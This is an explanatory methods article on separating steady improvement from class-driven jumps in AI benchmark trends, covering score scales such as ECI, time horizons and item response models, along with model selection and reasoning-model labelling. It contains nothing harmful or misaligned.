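# Separating steady model improvement from the jump that comes with a new model class in benchmark trends

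## What is being separated, and why one trend line cannot show it

AI benchmark scores rise from year to year as companies release newer models. They sometimes also jump because of a new model class, which is a group of models built or run in a similar way. The best-known example is reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Separating steady improvement from the effect of a new class means splitting a measured gain into the improvement that would have happened without the new class, a one-off jump, and a change in the pace of progress.

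### Benchmarks and reasoning models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) is a benchmark based on a detective board game. A model reads eleven cases clue by clue and answers 37 questions, each graded from 0 to 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 overall, about level with the average of five human players (1.43), and the later GPT-5 scored 2.10. Such scores are only a proxy for usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

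Analysts usually plot scores against release date. Forecasters need a slope in points per year, and the date is public for nearly every model, while companies seldom disclose how much computing power or data they used to train it. Release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, such as larger training runs, better data and better methods, and has no effect of its own. Because companies also release many small, cheap models, analysts often plot only the frontier series, which consists of the models that beat every earlier one on release.

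A language model writes its output one small piece of text at a time. Older models, which Leelawat and Griffin call completion models, start answering immediately unless the user asks them to work step by step. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was rewarded for both correct final answers and readable working. Reasoning models therefore differ from completion models in how they are trained and in how much computation they use on each question.

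### Two scales of ability

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time, because scores stop rising once the best models answer almost everything correctly. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. To cover a longer period, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. Many models have results on several of these benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the overlaps to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. A model gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, but differences between models and between slopes can be compared. The designers intend the step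 from 100 to 110 to be as large as the step from 140 to 150.

The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, expresses ability as a length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on tasks that ran from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a trading tool with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). They then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

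p(success) = σ((log h − log t_task) · β)

Here t_task is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Plots use the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

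The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

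### The equation and its three parts

On either scale, the simplest description that keeps the parts of a gain apart is

score = a + b·t + R·(Δ + g·(t − τ))

The release date t counts years from a chosen start. The old class scores a at that start and improves by b per year. The class indicator R is 1 for models of the new class and 0 for all others, and τ is the date the new class appears. The level shift Δ is the height of the new class above the old line at τ. The new class improves by b + g per year, where g is the slope change.

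For an old-class model, everything after R drops out, leaving the line a + b·t. A new-class model follows a line with its own height and slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this a "reasoning split" and fits it as two independent lines. The two forms are equivalent because two lines need two heights and two slopes, and the equation also has four parameters (a, b, Δ and g). Epoch found both a jump and a faster pace among reasoning models on three of the four measures it tried.

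Take an old-class model released at date t₀, before the new class appeared, and a new-class model released at a later date T. If both lie on their lines, the gain from one to the other is

gain = b·(T − t₀) + Δ + g·(T − τ)

The term b·(T − t₀) is the old-trend continuation, the gain that would have come had the old class kept improving at its earlier rate. Δ is a one-time gain whose size does not depend on T. The slope change contributes g·(T − τ), which starts at zero and grows with T. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the improvement on their benchmark to a step, which is a claim about Δ's share of the improvement. If g is not zero, such a claim must state a date, because the old and new trend lines are not parallel and the distance between them depends on when it is measured. If g is 8 points a year, placing τ three months later adds 2 points to Δ even though the scores are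 unchanged.

### Two histories, one final score

A single trend line does not show whether a new model class brought a jump in scores or faster improvement. In an invented example, an old class starts at 100 points and gains 6 a year, and a new class appears in year 2. In the jump history, the new class starts 12 points above the old line and then improves at the old rate (Δ = 12, g = 0). In the pace history, it starts on the old line but improves twice as fast (Δ = 0, g = 6).

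| Year | Old class alone | Jump history | Pace history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 124 | 112 |
| 3 | 118 | 130 | 124 |
| 4 | 124 | 136 | 136 |
| 6 | 136 | 148 | 160 |

By year 4, both histories have reached 136, a gain of 36 points. The old trend accounts for 24 of those points. The remaining 12 come from the jump in one history and from the faster pace in the other. By year 6, the histories are 12 points apart.

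A straight line fitted by least squares to the five yearly scores from year 0 to year 4 has a slope of 9.6 points a year in the jump history and 9.0 in the pace history. No class in either history improved at those rates; the true rates are 6 and 12. Extended to year 6, the line gives 157.6 for the jump history, almost 10 points too high, and 151.6 for the pace history, more than 8 too low. These forecasts also rank the two histories in the wrong order. A shorter window does not help, because the line through the jump history over years 1 to 3 has a slope of 12, which suggests that the pace doubled when it never changed.

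Real trend lines depend on their window in the same way. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for models from 2019 onward, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The doubling time would shorten like this if steady improvement sped up, but it could also shorten because a jump accounts for more of the total gain in a shorter window.

The distinction matters most to people who extrapolate from the trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions for the year. The doubling pace of 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra set a median guess of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks,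 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

A forecaster can also expect too much from a new way of training. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen reasonably compelling arguments that scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, Greenblatt saw the horizon double about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically, with no very large jumps.

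A future class could bring another jump, which cannot be predicted from the values of Δ and g estimated from the reasoning models. A jump is also hard to recognise as it happens. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached an ECI of 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that this was "just one data point". A single high score can result from a new jump, a steeper slope or ordinary scatter around the old line.

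### The history that did not happen

Both Δ and g compare the new class with the old class continuing alone, which nobody can observe after a while because companies moved their best efforts to reasoning models. In its comparison of the two ECI trends, Epoch AI treats GPT-4.5, from 27 February 2025, as the last non-reasoning model and every later release as a reasoning model. The newest record-setting reasoning model in that comparison dates from June 2026, so comparing the trends at that point extends the old line more than fifteen months past its last observation.

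The extension may be wrong in either direction. If reasoning training had never worked, the companies would have spent the same money and staff on something else, and the old class might have sped up. It might also have run into diminishing returns. If the old class in the jump history above had slowed to 3 points a year after year 2, it would have reached 118 by year 4 instead of 124, and the jump from the new class would be 18 points instead of 12. The observed scores are the same in each case, so fitting the data better cannot settle the question. Using the earlier rate b is a reasonable default assumption, but it grows weaker with each year of extension.

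### Date and class move together

The main difficulty is that new classes arrive late. If every model before τ belonged to the old class and every model after it to the new one, R would only show whether a model came before or after τ, and Δ and g would absorb anything else that changed around then. Class and date can be separated only if there is a period in which companies release both kinds of model. In Epoch's ECI data the two frontier series overlap for 168 days, from 12 September 2024 to 27 February 2025. Only 2 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models and 5 of the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models fall within that period. Other things also changed in those months. Epoch AI lists more computation used for answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning after the initial training, and written-out working, and notes that these are correlated but not identical.

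A dispute over Anthropic's models shows that a class label may not identify what caused a change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's progress in October 2026 and found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but warned in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed one such interpretation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On this reading, progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and both breaks may come from the same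 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Yet Epoch's list of reasoning models already includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If nostalgebraist's dates are right, Anthropic had a model in the new class months before its pace changed, and no single τ fits both companies.

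## Choosing a score scale that does not create or hide a jump

Splitting a gain into an old trend, a jump and a change of pace requires adding and subtracting scores, so one point has to represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. The percentage of correct answers doesn't meet this requirement because it registers improvement only on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. When nearly every question is too hard or too easy for a model, few such questions remain, so scores move slowly near 0% and 100%.

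Logits show how strong the bend is. The logit of a success rate p is log(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 at 50% and has no floor or ceiling. A gain of one logit takes a model from 5% to about 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. Each of these gains multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but the percentage rises by 7.5, 23 and 3 points respectively.

Suppose a company releases one model a year, each exactly one logit better than the last, and the first scores 5%. The series then runs 5%, 12.5%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89%, 95.5%. An analyst who saw only the first four scores would conclude that the yearly gain had tripled, and one who saw only the last four would conclude that progress was fading, although the yearly gain in logits never changed. Percentage scores can also hide a real jump. If the old class is already at 95%, a new class one logit above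 the old trend line adds only 3 points.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about metrics that create jumps concerns model size, not release date. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are missing in small language models and appear suddenly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their thesis that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

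*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest way a score scale can create a jump. A model's underlying score rises smoothly with size, but the benchmark awards a point only when that score passes a threshold. Requiring an exact match has a similar effect on long answers. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct 3% of the time. This rises to 11% at 80% per part, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%.

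Later studies found that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored models saved at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval. They used accuracy, the probability a model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss, the model's error at predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA under a probability-based metric. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), abrupt changes of behaviour during training remained when the researchers used probabilities instead of right-or-wrong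 scores.

Evidence from large collections of models suggests the opposite. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of two leaderboard snapshots, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These results may be compatible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random seed used in training. Larger models succeed more often. An average over many such models would rise smoothly even though each model makes a sudden transition.

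Release-date trend analyses are worth repeating on a continuous scale, because a jump that disappears there came from the scoring. If the jump remains, it still needs an explanation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Straightening a single benchmark

Converting percentages to logits removes the bend but makes scores near the ends very noisy. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct adds 0.04 logits, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. One lucky answer near the ceiling can therefore look like a jump. The logit is infinite at 0% or 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI handles this by moving extreme scores to 0.1% or 99.9%, and it includes a model only if the model has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

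The logit also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. Random guessing gives 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. For one of its indices, Epoch AI corrects both problems before fitting:

corrected score = max(0, (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate))

Correcting for a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum score of 95% changes raw scores of 30% and 40% to 7% and 21%. The gap between them grows from 0.44 to 1.27 logits, so an uncorrected trend would show only about a third of the gain. Near the maximum, the correction also widens the gap between raw scores of 90% and 94%, from 0.55 to 1.67 logits.

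Time horizons need a logarithm for a different reason. They have no ceiling, but they grow so unevenly in minutes that the latest model always dominates. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. In minutes, that update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was an advance of 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, to Opus 4.5. Fitting a straight line to raw minutes would make almost every recent release look like a jump.

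### Item response models

Logits put one benchmark on an even scale, but they do not show whether 60% on one test is better than 40% on another. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, solve this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The simplest is the Rasch model:

logit p = θ − d

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and p is the chance of a correct answer, which is 50% when the two are equal. An extra unit of ability adds one logit on every question. The two-parameter logistic model drops that restriction:

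p = σ(α(θ − d))

The new parameter α, called discrimination, sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 2, one unit of ability adds two logits. Lewis points out that METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human working time as difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas an ordinary item response model estimates it from the answers.

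The same gain in ability looks like a larger jump on a more discriminating test. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (a test of machine-learning programming) and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) are equally difficult. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50% on either.

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
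| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

A ten-point gain in ability raises a model's score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. An analyst who looked only at ARC-AGI could mistake ordinary progress for a jump.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The ECI grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, treating each benchmark's average score as if it were the answer to one question:

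score = σ(α(C − D))

In the formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula doesn't include release dates or training compute, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

An invented example shows how benchmarks are joined when every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, which makes the hard benchmark two units more difficult. Model B is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so it is two units above A. Model C is tested only on the easy one and scores 27%, so it is one unit below A. B and C are therefore three units apart, although they share no benchmark. This comparison is possible only because A is tested on both, which is why Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They kept 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

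The scores alone do not determine the scale. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4.5 had a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the frontier series rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The choice of benchmarks made little difference to this overall rate. When they repeatedly dropped a random share of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54.

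Ho and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a sudden acceleration on the scale. They simulated models whose pace of improvement doubled at a known date, generated benchmark scores from them, and fitted a trend with one breakpoint, without specifying its date. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the fit detected the doubling within two to three months. However, in simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

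On real data, the procedure put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set for an acceleration. The break also comes five months before o1, which counts against reasoning models as the explanation. The simulated trends changed slope but did not jump, so the experiment does not show how often the procedure would mistake a jump for a change of slope. Epoch AI adds in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more gradual than a change at a single breakpoint.

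### Why old scores change

The current index uses the same formula but a different fitting method, which gives each model a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because their scores define the scale. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI can shift slightly even if the model isn't retested, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together. If new models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty may fall, which changes the estimates for older models tested on it. Epoch may also change the two reference models in future.

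An analyst should therefore take every score from one dated version of the index. If the old model's score comes from last year's version and the new model's from this year's, Δ will include the change of scale. Stretching the whole scale is less harmful because it changes Δ and g in points but not the ratio between two slopes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one of the paper's units corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year to about 13 points a year.

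### What the scale still assumes

The ECI's even steps come from the logistic curve, but that curve is not the only one that fits the data. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was equally good (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve). Lewis concludes that the index ranks models reliably but does not reliably measure the distances between them. He considers the choice of curve a minor issue for broad trends, because replacing each ECI score with the model's rank gives similar results.

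Lewis is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. On average, the new benchmarks separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index increasingly measures what reasoning models do best, part of the 2024 acceleration could come from the change in the tests.

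METR's time horizon may have a similar problem, because its task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short ones. Lewis suggests that the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between stronger and weaker models, because a model must get many small steps right in a row. If so, the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the same distortion could affect both.

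This remains a hypothesis. Lewis acknowledges in the notes to the essay that the discrimination figures could also have a simpler explanation: newer benchmarks really do discriminate better between models, and the statistical model corrects for this properly. Older benchmarks may also look less discriminating because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on them. Lewis did not refit the index separately on earlier and later benchmarks, reasoning that having less data in each fit might hide even a real acceleration.

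A single score is also limited if abilities do not improve together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard. One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Yet under the best-fitting methods, three factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark better than one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both patterns. If a new class has an unusual mix of strengths, the apparent size of its jump may therefore depend on which tests the index includes.

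### CurveShift: does progress favour hard tasks?

If reasoning models improved mainly on hard problems, a single ability score would not show it. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *CurveShift* by comparing models released before September 2024, when o1 appeared, with those released since. They began with METR's tasks, grouped by how long people take to complete them, and measured how fast success rates rose in each group. They then fitted a Rasch model in which a single ability rises over time and task difficulties stay fixed, to see what pattern that rise alone would produce.

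| Human time for the task | Before o1 (percentage points a year) | Since o1 | Since o1, predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest progress appears to have moved from short tasks to long ones. The Rasch model reproduces most of this shift, including the peak at 15 to 60 minutes. As ability rose, scores on short tasks reached their ceiling and longer tasks entered the steep middle of the curve. Only the longest tasks improved much faster than the Rasch model predicted. We can't tell from METR's data whether the AI models caused this, because newer models also ran with newer agent software.

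To avoid that problem, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that models answer without agent software. Their data covered 66 models and 1,055 problems. People had labelled the problems easy (322), medium (383) or hard (350) without reference to the models' results. Across all models, the success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium and 18% on hard.

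They first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and then froze it. Next they fitted the hard problems with this equation:

logit p = α_hard · θ + c + δ · post

Here θ is the frozen ability, c adjusts for the difficulty of each hard problem, and post is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. The quantity of interest is δ, which is how much better the newer models do on hard problems than their easy and medium results predict.

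Freezing matters because fitting a model to all problems at once can hide the effect. Unexpected success on hard problems can instead raise the estimate of general ability or lower the estimated difficulty of those problems. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5 logits, a test based on such a fit recovered only 0.016. When the researchers estimated the discrimination of the hard problems, α_hard, together with δ, the sign of δ changed with the starting values of the calculation. They therefore set α_hard by hand and reported the result for several values.

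If hard problems discriminate as sharply as the others (α_hard = 1), the leftover gain is about 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. Resampling the problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67 logits. At the best estimate of α_hard, 0.83, the gain is 0.74 logits, and it disappears only when α_hard reaches about 1.22. Ten attempts would not have closed the gap for the older models, which solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and 7.0% within ten, while the newer models solved 27.6% in one.

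The gain is uneven across companies. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduces the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. Comparing older and newer models within the same company gives a gain of 0.52 logits, but without OpenAI the gain is 0.19 and the interval includes zero. The result is therefore fairly reliable for new problems of the same kind, but much less so for a company outside the sample.

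Reasoning training explains at most part of the gain. Among models released since September 2024, Meng and colleagues compared the 32 reasoning models with the others. Both groups gained about 0.33 logits on hard problems, and the reasoning models gained a further 0.29, so more than half of the reasoning models' gain also appeared in the other models. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because the extra gain was slightly negative in an earlier, less complete sample.

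The timing suggests gradual growth more than a one-off step. When Meng and colleagues replaced the before-and-after split with a continuous trend, the advantage on hard problems grew by 1.03 logits a year. When they instead kept the split and moved its date from late May 2024 to the start of 2025, the estimated effect rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.67. A single step in September should have produced the largest effect with the split at that date, because a later split puts some of the improved models in the older group.

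The δ of 0.40 logits measures only the extra gain on hard problems, not the whole jump from reasoning models, because the frozen ability already includes any improvement on easy and medium problems. The finding also applies only to competitive programming, where problems are short and fully specified and a computer can check the answers. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat the test on mathematics contests from 2025, but each contest had results for at most two models from before September 2024. Companies no longer offer the leading closed models from that period, so nobody can run them on a new benchmark.

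## Choosing the models, their dates and their class labels

Once the scores are on a suitable scale, an analyst has to decide which models to include, what date to give each one, and which models belong to the new class. Each choice can change the estimated jump even if no score changes.

### Which models to include

Using every model gives the most data and shows how the typical release improves, but the mix of releases changes over time. On 18 September 2024, six days after OpenAI released o1-preview, Alibaba released six sizes of its programming model Qwen2.5-Coder. Epoch AI gives them ECI scores from 87 to 119, all below the 126 it gives GPT-4, which was eighteen months older. Including these six models in the fit lowers the old class's trend line just as the new class appears, which makes the jump look larger.

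For its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI left the small models out and prepared the rest of the data in four ways.

| Version of the data | Data points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Models that beat every earlier release | How fast do records rise? |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | How much better is a company's next flagship? |
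| Daily maximum | The best score so far, one value per day | What could a user get on a given day? |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between consecutive records, one value per day | How fast did the best score rise, whatever the rhythm of releases? |

Epoch's broad conclusions were the same in all four versions. Three of the four come from the same short list of records, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than four independent versions would provide.

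A record series discards most of the data. In an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, only 17 of 149 models set a record, and a model can narrowly miss one by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 (90% interval 153.3 to 156.6), 0.09 points below the record GPT-5.2 Pro had set two months earlier. The points also depend on one another, since a model that scores too high by chance can keep a better model out of the series. Because the series can never fall, it retains scores that are too high by chance and drops those that are too low.

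It also matters whether a model must beat all earlier models to count as a record, or only those of its own class. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, no non-reasoning model set an overall record after o1-mini appeared on 12 September 2024. A series of overall records therefore has no period with models of both classes, and without that overlap the effect of class can't be separated from the effect of date. Epoch's September analysis kept the overlap by using records within each class.

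Using named releases avoids the dependence between records, but makes the choice of models depend on how companies name them. The rule excludes DeepSeek-R1 because of its maker. It would probably also exclude o1-mini, whose name suggests a minor variant. But o1-mini scored higher than o1-preview (136.6 against 135.8) and is the first record in Epoch's reasoning series.

### When frequent releases look like fast progress

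GPT-4 held the highest ECI for about a year. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The shift to shorter leads can by itself look like faster progress.

Suppose the companies' best internal technology improves by a steady 6 points a year. With yearly releases, the best public model is on average six months out of date, or 3 points behind. With monthly releases, it is about two weeks out of date, or 0.25 points behind. Moving from yearly to monthly releases raises the daily maximum an average of 2.75 points above its old trend, even though the technology improves no faster. In a plot of records, more frequent releases also give the recent period more data points, and so more influence on a fitted line.

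Interpolation removes most of this effect, but it blurs jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 twelve weeks later. A straight line between them shows this jump as steady growth of 29 points a year, with daily scores that no model had. Daily values also exaggerate the amount of data. The reasoning records in the September table cover 636 days but come from only 13 models, so a standard error that treats every day as a separate observation will be far too small.

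Gaps in testing have a similar effect to gaps between releases. METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that bear on risk. In May 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without an estimate.

### One model at several settings

Many reasoning models have effort settings that control how long they think, so one model can have several scores. For the ECI, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings, regardless of cost. It merges versions only if they have the same name and release day. METR's time horizons for o1, o3 and GPT-5 come from medium effort, whereas the ECI file that Epoch published alongside them lists all three at high effort. A jump on one scale may therefore include more thinking time than a jump on the other.

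Counting each configuration as a separate model can also change a result. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from benchmark scores, their common factor's share of the common variation fell by 14.9 percentage points with each configuration counted separately, and by 24.1 with each base model counted once. Only the larger drop passed the threshold Zhu had set in advance. The choice mattered less for Meng and colleagues. Combining the configurations of each base model reduced their 66 rows to 57, and the extra gain on hard problems fell only from 0.45 to 0.44 logits before correction for bias.

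### Assigning the class labels

In its September 2026 comparison, Epoch AI labelled every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The cutoff fits what OpenAI announced at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-4.5 "our last non-chain-of-thought model" in a post quoted by Willison (2025). But OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate thinking stage, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, and other companies kept releasing such models.

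| Model without a thinking stage | Release date | ECI | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | Non-reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | 24 March 2025 | 137.1 | Reasoning |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 137.5 | Reasoning |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.6 | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 25 July 2025 | 139.0 | Reasoning |

These labels don't affect the reasoning record series, because by then o1 had already reached 142.7 and none of the four later models came close to a record. They do shorten the non-reasoning series by four and a half months, because they exclude Kimi K2, which beat GPT-4.5 by almost 3 points. In a regression on all models, non-reasoning models labeled as reasoning models lower the new class's average and shrink the estimated jump.

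Models with a thinking switch are harder to label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer at once or think first, so the label applies to the run, not the model. An analyst who has scores for both modes can enter them as two rows, as Meng and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The ECI has only one row for each model, usually based mostly on thinking runs. Adjustable effort makes the label even less precise, because R is 1 whether a model thinks for a few seconds or for an hour. If companies allow more thinking with each generation, the effect of the extra computation becomes part of the slope change g.

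A third difficulty is distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. An ordinary model trained on a reasoning model's written-out solutions may pick up some of that model's skill and still answer immediately. Labelling it non-reasoning puts part of the new class's effect into the old trend, which makes both Δ and g look smaller, but labelling it reasoning groups it with models that reason before they answer.

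It is seldom possible to tell from scores alone whether an ordinary model was trained on a reasoning model's output. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 133.1 for the December 2024 version to 137.1 for the March 2025 version, and DeepSeek released R1 between the two. Training on R1's output could account for some of the gain, but so could better data or a better training method. Meng and colleagues found that ordinary models released since September 2024 also improved on hard problems, and the same explanations are possible there.

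### When the old class runs out

Under Epoch's rule, R is 1 for every model after February 2025. New releases still improve the estimate of the reasoning slope, b + g, but they say nothing further about b. Because Epoch fits the two lines independently, the uncertainty in g is

Var(g) = Var(slope of the new class) + Var(b)

Even with a thousand more reasoning models, the second term would stay where it was in February 2025.

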